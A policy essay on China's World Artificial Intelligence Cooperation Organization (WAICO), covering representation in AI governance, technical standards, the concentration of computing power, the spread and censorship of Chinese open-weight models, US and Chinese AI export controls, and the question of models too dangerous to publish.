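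China's best answer to the concern that WAICO undermines the UN is that Secretary-General Guterres attended the ceremony. At the conference the next day, he called WAICO a "natural development" of the Initiative, according to Xinhua. He probably would not have welcomed an organization that he thought was undermining the UN. But he could not speak for the member states, and he had spent much of the year seeking money for AI in developing countries, so he had good reason to encourage any government willing to help.

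Guterres also told the conference that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies" and that every nation needs a seat at the table. Chinese officials can quote this against Washington, but it also applies to WAICO, whose 38 countries are far from every nation and include no leading AI power except China. WAICO could supply useful training without being a place where the world settles rules for AI. The charge that it bypasses the UN will be much stronger if WAICO's Council starts to write such rules.

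Members and their supporters mostly talk about representation. Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, said at the conference that WAICO could become a leading institution in shaping the future of AI. The RCC, which brings together the communications authorities of former Soviet states, counted six of its members among the first signatories. In *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), it expressed hope for rules that would also suit countries still building their digital capacity. The Pakistani columnist Hasan Muhammad argued in *WAICO 2026 Signals a Shift in Global Tech Governance* (2026) that "unilateral governance" was giving way to something more representative. Tokayev spoke as a guest in Shanghai and Muhammad wrote for a Chinese state outlet, so neither was likely to be critical. But their shared complaint about representation is reasonable.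 SESEC compares WAICO with the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence, which works with the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. None of the 37 states that signed in July belongs to the OECD.

### Whose standards

SESEC mainly worries that WAICO will spread standards that China has written. Technical standards specify things like how engineers test an AI system, what format its data takes, and how one product connects to another. They also affect which suppliers can sell their products. If a country's hospitals adopt a standard that fits one supplier's products, switching to another supplier later means new tests, new software and perhaps new equipment.

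The RCC's account of WAICO's main functions gives the worry some support, since it lists "harmonizing technical standards" first, followed by making systems work together. SESEC does not include standards among the three work priorities, so the RCC, a communications body that regularly works with standards, may have given them more prominence than WAICO will. Common standards would also help the smaller members. A start-up in Nairobi could sell its product in Dar es Salaam without paying for a second set of tests.

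SESEC leaves it open whether WAICO will produce "genuine pluralism" or the adoption of Chinese-led standards in practice, and points out that most members have limited technical capabilities. China could get its standards adopted without coercion, simply by bringing the first draft to a working group in which few other members had the engineers to write an alternative. Russia and Brazil could probably contest such a draft, but Togo or Lesotho would first need more people able to assess it. Training could supply them, although people who learn the subject on Chinese courses may well learn the Chinese standards first.

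## Access to chips and models

Most of the countries WAICO is supposed to help own very little of the computing power AI needs. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) studied about 500 large clusters of AI chips and found roughly 75 per cent of their combined performance in the United States and 15 per cent in China. The sample covers perhaps a tenth to a fifth of the world's total, so the shares are rough, but they leave only about 10 per cent for all other countries combined.

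AI use is spread more evenly. Microsoft (2026) estimated in *Global AI Adoption in 2025* that about 25 per cent of working-age people in the Global North used generative AI in the second half of 2025, compared with 14 per cent in the Global South. The gap had widened by almost a percentage point in six months. Training a chatbot requires a computing cluster, whereas people can use one with just a phone and an internet connection. A country could therefore come fairly close to an equal right to use AI while remaining very far from an equal right to develop it.

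### What a free model supplies

Chinese companies have done more to meet the Initiative's call for open-source sharing than any other part of it, mostly by releasing open-weight models. Anyone with suitable hardware can download such a model's parameters (the numbers it learned in training) and run or modify the model. *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (2026), from the Indian think tank Takshashila, distinguishes this from true open source, where the developer also publishes the training code and data so that others can rebuild the whole system. Someone who downloads an open-weight model usually can't find out what data it was trained on.

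A free model removes the cost of training, the largest single expense, but someone still has to supply the computing power to run it. A hospital or ministry can keep its data on its own machines, and the developer cannot take the model back.

Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI launched in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. If engineers compress each one to four bits, the model fills about 1.4 terabytes. A server with eight of Nvidia's H200 chips has about 1.1 terabytes of chip memory, so the model needs at least two. At an assumed $300,000 per server, that is $600,000 before networking, cooling and spare parts. The two servers can draw around 20 kilowatts, which over a year costs about $26,000 at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour. This setup might serve a university or a ministry. To run the most capable open models at full capacity, a user may need hardware worth millions of dollars,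 according to Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*

Electricity is a small part of that bill, but a country with daily power cuts must also pay for generators or batteries. Smaller models cost much less. One with eight billion parameters can run on a good laptop and may be enough for summarizing documents or answering routine questions from farmers.

Language gaps are harder to fix with money alone. Models process text in pieces called tokens, and *Language Model Tokenizers Introduce Unfairness Between Languages* (Petrov, La Malfa and colleagues, 2023) found that the same text can need up to 15 times as many tokens in one language as in another. Speakers of languages that need more tokens wait longer and pay more, often for worse answers. Open weights let local engineers train a model further on their own language, which a closed model may not allow, but the engineers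 first need the texts and the skills.

### American chip controls

In October 2022 the United States restricted the export to China of chip-making equipment and the most powerful chips for training language models, according to Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek*. Exporters need a licence to send China any chip above a set level of performance. The rules also cover some chips that foreign factories make with American technology, so China can't simply order the same chips from Taiwan.

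The United States extended its controls to third countries because chips can be resold. The October 2023 rule required licences for advanced chips going to more than 40 further countries, including Kazakhstan and Vietnam, which have both since joined WAICO. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration went much further with a framework that would have capped the number of chips most countries could buy. The Trump administration withdrew it that May, before most of it took effect. Chinese commentators still cite it. *“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026), published by Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), a social media account of China's state broadcaster, used the framework as its main example of American discrimination by destination but did not mention that Washington had dropped it.

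Washington's concerns have expanded from chips used for weapons and military planning to the models themselves. In June 2026 it barred foreign nationals from accessing Fable and Mythos, the most advanced models of the American company Anthropic. Officials feared that military intelligence in China, Russia and elsewhere would misuse them, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026). Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Washington soon lifted the controls on Fable, but in early July only "trusted" American organizations could use Mythos, which can find and exploit software flaws. A hospital in Brazil or a bank in Kenya that had built a service on Fable would have lost it overnight for reasons unrelated to either country.

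The chip controls have probably slowed China but not stopped it. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), a Reuters report, says they have helped keep American companies in the lead. Yet ETO's *Chinese AI undercuts American models* (2026), a digest of the Chinese press, includes a report that large Chinese companies were increasingly buying Nvidia's export-controlled B300 chips directly.

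BOFIT (2026), a research institute of the Bank of Finland, reports that the controls also pushed Chinese developers towards efficient models and larger user bases, and that many kept their models open to attract users. Poorer countries may welcome this side effect. Chinese companies might have done some of this anyway, since free releases are a good way to become known.

For most developing countries, though, the price of a chip is a bigger obstacle than an American licence.

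### How far the Chinese models have spread

*Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission, reports that by March 2026 developers had published more than 100,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) puts total Qwen downloads at nearly one billion. Downloads exaggerate the number of users, because an automated system may fetch the same model thousands of times. Microsoft's estimates of use are a better guide for poorer countries. They put use of DeepSeek, another Chinese model, at two to four times as high in Africa as in other regions.

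Low prices make Chinese models easier to access. China AI Dispatch's *The Daily Driver* (2026) reports that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, costs about one-sixth as much to use online as OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Users of Chinese models also give up less quality than they used to. According to Chatham House, Kimi K3 ranked third in August 2026 on the Vals Index, a ranking of language models, behind two of Anthropic's Claude models. However, Webster cites a joint US–UK government analysis that rated the offensive cyber capabilities of the top Chinese models as significantly behind.

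No law or treaty requires a Chinese company to keep giving models away. DeepLearning.AI's *Qwen3.7-Max Challenges Google for Third Place* notes that Alibaba had stopped releasing the weights of its best Qwen models by late 2025. A later top model, Qwen3.8-Max, does have an open version. Webster thinks open release brings Chinese companies attention, investment and talent, and suits firms that lack the chips to serve every customer themselves. Those reasons could disappear once a company has enough customers and chips. By then many users may find it expensive to leave. Vaknin (2026), in *WAICO and the Struggle to Shape the Global AI Order*, expects switching to become more expensive as people build applications and train staff around Chinese models.

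Censorship is a concern even for users who run a model on their own servers. China requires public AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and Webster points out that developers build some of that political discipline into the model's weights. In 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested several DeepSeek models and found that they repeated misleading Chinese official narratives four times as often as American models did. The centre is part of a rival government, but anyone can repeat such a test on a downloaded model.

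Users can also remove some of the censorship. The American company Perplexity retrained DeepSeek's R1 model in 2025 to answer questions that the original avoided. A school in Nairobi that uses the original for history lessons is unlikely to retrain it, and may not notice what is missing. The censorship is hard to reconcile with the Initiative's objection to using an advantage in AI to manipulate opinion abroad, although Chinese developers are mainly trying to satisfy regulators at home.

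### China's draft export controls

On 16 October 2026, almost exactly three years after Xi announced the Initiative, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's catalogue of banned and restricted technology exports. Companies would be barred from exporting 14 of them and would need a licence to export the other 26. Of the 40, 23 concern AI, 12 solar power and 5 biomedicine. The ministries opened the draft to public comment until 15 November.

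The table lists the main AI provisions. "Core data" and "important data" are categories in Chinese security law, and core data is the more sensitive.

| Treatment | What it would apply to |
|---|---|
| Banned | Models that offer services after training on China's core data; high-performance agents mainly for critical infrastructure, defence or core government work; AI that generates and mutates malicious code |
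| Licence needed | Models trained on important data; the core technology of very large or leading models; AI-assisted searches for software flaws; design of AI chips; fast connections inside large computing clusters |
| Automatic licence | Open-source releases; Chinese companies' own computing centres abroad; joint research using foreign resources; work on international standards |
| Not covered | Access through websites, apps and other online services; lightweight versions on a user's device; technology already public |

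According to 荣 (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, a model counts as very large or leading if its developer used at least 10²⁶ computing operations, it has at least two trillion parameters, or it ranks among the ten most capable in the world. Kimi K3 exceeds the parameter limit but is exempt from the controls because its weights are already public. Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 also exceeds the limit but is not exempt because it is a closed model.

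An automatic licence should take almost no time. China's Ministry of Commerce describes the process as 即报即出, which roughly means that a company files its papers and exports. But because the company must still file, officials would learn of each release beforehand. If they later decided that a model was too sensitive, they would already have a procedure for delaying it.

Since 16 October, regardless of the consultation, exporters of any listed technology have had to register before they transfer ownership, license it for use abroad or pass control to a foreign owner. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) reports that this includes exports already under way. According to 玉渊谭天, DeepSeek and MiniMax registered within about a week and completed both open releases and licences for use abroad. By early December the ministries had not published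 a final catalogue, so the registration duty remained in force but the bans and licences were still proposals.

The draft is milder than what officials had been discussing. In the summer, the commerce ministry met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to the most advanced models, including open ones, The Straits Times reported. The companies' objections probably helped soften it, since lawyers who took part in the consultations said the draft reflected many of those objections, according to 玉渊谭天.

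### Does the draft contradict the Initiative?

China is open to the charge of inconsistency. In 2023 it condemned "technological monopolies" and asked for AI technology to be open to the public, but in 2026 it proposed to decide which AI technology foreigners may have. China AI Dispatch's *The Silicon Curtain*, written when the restrictions were still a rumour, described them as the behaviour of a supplier that no longer wants to give its product away. On 4 December, seven weeks after publishing its own draft restrictions, China welcomed the latest UN vote for its peaceful-uses resolution and condemned the abuse of export controls.

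China's commerce ministry replies that "the vast majority" of AI technologies "will remain freely exportable" (China Daily, *Draft revision aims to better streamline tech exports*, 2026). It says the limits are meant to prevent misuse, such as attacks on critical infrastructure, and do not target any country. 玉渊谭天 says Washington sorts buyers by nationality and alliance, while China would sort technologies by measurable features.

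The first part of that reply is mostly right. A developer in Dakar who downloads an open Chinese model or pays for one online would notice no difference. ChinaTechNews.com's *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) also found little sign that ordinary users would lose access.

The risk of misuse explains only some of the items on the list. It is a good reason to ban software that writes and disguises malicious code, but a poor reason to restrict a model simply for ranking in the world's top ten, since a high rank is evidence that a model is competitive but little evidence that it is dangerous. Misuse is even less able to explain the solar technologies, although the ministry points to their uses in space and defence.

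Chinese commentators also openly describe the export controls as a way to protect China's technology. In Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), the trade scholar Cui Fan says the catalogue of controlled technologies helps to stop other countries from "cherry-picking" China's best technology. Rong traces the policy partly to Manus, an AI start-up that moved from China to Singapore and agreed to sell itself to the American company Meta. Beijing blocked the deal in April 2026, protecting a valuable asset from a rival, much as Washington does with chips.

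The claim to treat all countries alike also needs qualifying, because the commerce ministry promises "more convenience and support" for exports that WAICO members need for capacity-building, sharing technology and writing rules together. Any state may join WAICO, so this is much less restrictive than an embargo. Still, India and Nigeria had not joined by the end of July, and a Chinese company might find it harder to share a restricted technology with them than with Kenya.

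The demand for non-obstruction does not settle whether either country's restrictions are allowed, because the Chinese version forbids only malicious obstruction and both governments say they are acting for security. If a sincere security reason is enough to justify a restriction, much of the American policy that China condemned in 2023 may be allowed too. If it isn't, China's draft is also at fault, though on a far smaller scale, since China is not trying to cut a whole country off from computing power.

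The exemptions mostly protect the use of AI. If a hospital in Jakarta wanted a Chinese company to install a closed, restricted model on the hospital's own servers, so that patients' records stayed in Indonesia, the company would need a licence. It would not need one if the hospital sent the records to the company's online service instead. Beijing thus leaves open the access that keeps customers dependent on the supplier, while keeping some control over the access from which engineers abroad could learn most. Automatic licences for open releases greatly reduce the effect of this control, but only as long as Chinese companies choose to release their best models openly.

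### Models too dangerous to share

Commercial motives make the Chinese draft easy to criticize, but they do not refute the safety argument. Some future model might enable a small group to shut down a power grid or make a biological weapon. It is hard to see how every country could have an equal right to such a model.

Chinese experts have begun to plan for such a case. At a meeting in May 2026, legal scholars proposed that developers of basic open-source tools only have to file a notice, while the most sensitive models stay unpublished or inside China, The Straits Times reported. Mark Witzke, a researcher on US-China technology policy, says China "may make the same calculation as the US" once its open models become as risky as Mythos (Shen, 2026, *China weighs open-weight AI's security risks against national tech innovation strategy*). Webster is less sure when this will happen. He infers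 from the continued releases that officials did not find the risk of existing models unacceptable, but he thinks cyber threats to China's own interests could change their minds.

Such officials can quote the Initiative's points on tiered management and human control, and its call for countries to work together against misuse by terrorists and organized criminals. Nobody can recall model weights after publishing them, so a government that takes these clauses seriously has to decide whether to allow a release before it happens. The commerce ministry already uses the Initiative's phrase about human control to defend its draft.

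A right with such a limit has precedents. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognizes an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy, on condition that countries without nuclear weapons do not acquire them, and inspectors check that they comply. China's peaceful-uses resolution takes its language from the treaty. Poorer countries might distrust a similar arrangement for AI, since the treaty let five states keep their weapons. Peaceful and harmful uses are also harder to separate in AI. A reactor and a bomb are different objects, but a bank and a thief can use the same model to find flaws in the bank's software, one to repair them and the other to break in.

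Because of that double use, withholding a model also harms the organizations denied it. While only trusted American organizations had Mythos, they could use it to repair their systems, but a bank in Dhaka could not. The Chinese security executive Zhou Hongyi has concluded that China must build its own equivalent of Mythos, which Bangladesh is unable to do.

*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) argued that some models may be too risky to publish and that developers should then find other ways to spread the benefits. The obvious alternative is supervised online access, which would let the bank in Dhaka scan its software while the supplier watched for abuse. It would also leave the bank exposed to a sudden withdrawal, as Anthropic's customers were in June. To approach equal access, the supplier would have to guarantee the service and publish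 its reasons for any refusal. Neither Washington nor Beijing has offered that for its most powerful models.

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) argues that the risk of an open model should be judged by how much it adds to what attackers can already do with other tools. By that test, a government that withholds a model may gain only a few months if a foreign company is about to publish something similar. Those months can be valuable if people use them to repair vulnerable systems, but a lasting limit would need agreement between the countries that can build such models.

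Someone would also have to judge which models are too dangerous. 玉渊谭天 points out that testing a model takes far less computing power than training one, so the leaders in AI need not be the only ones who can judge risk. Researchers in Brazil or Kenya could check a claim that a model is dangerous. But they would need access to the model, and governments are least likely to give foreign testers the models they most want to withhold.

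For now, the two leading powers, the United States and China, are talking mainly to each other. In September 2026 they set up a dialogue on advanced AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to AsiaOne. If they use the dialogue to agree on which models nobody should publish, they may make everyone safer, but the Initiative also promised other countries a voice in that decision.
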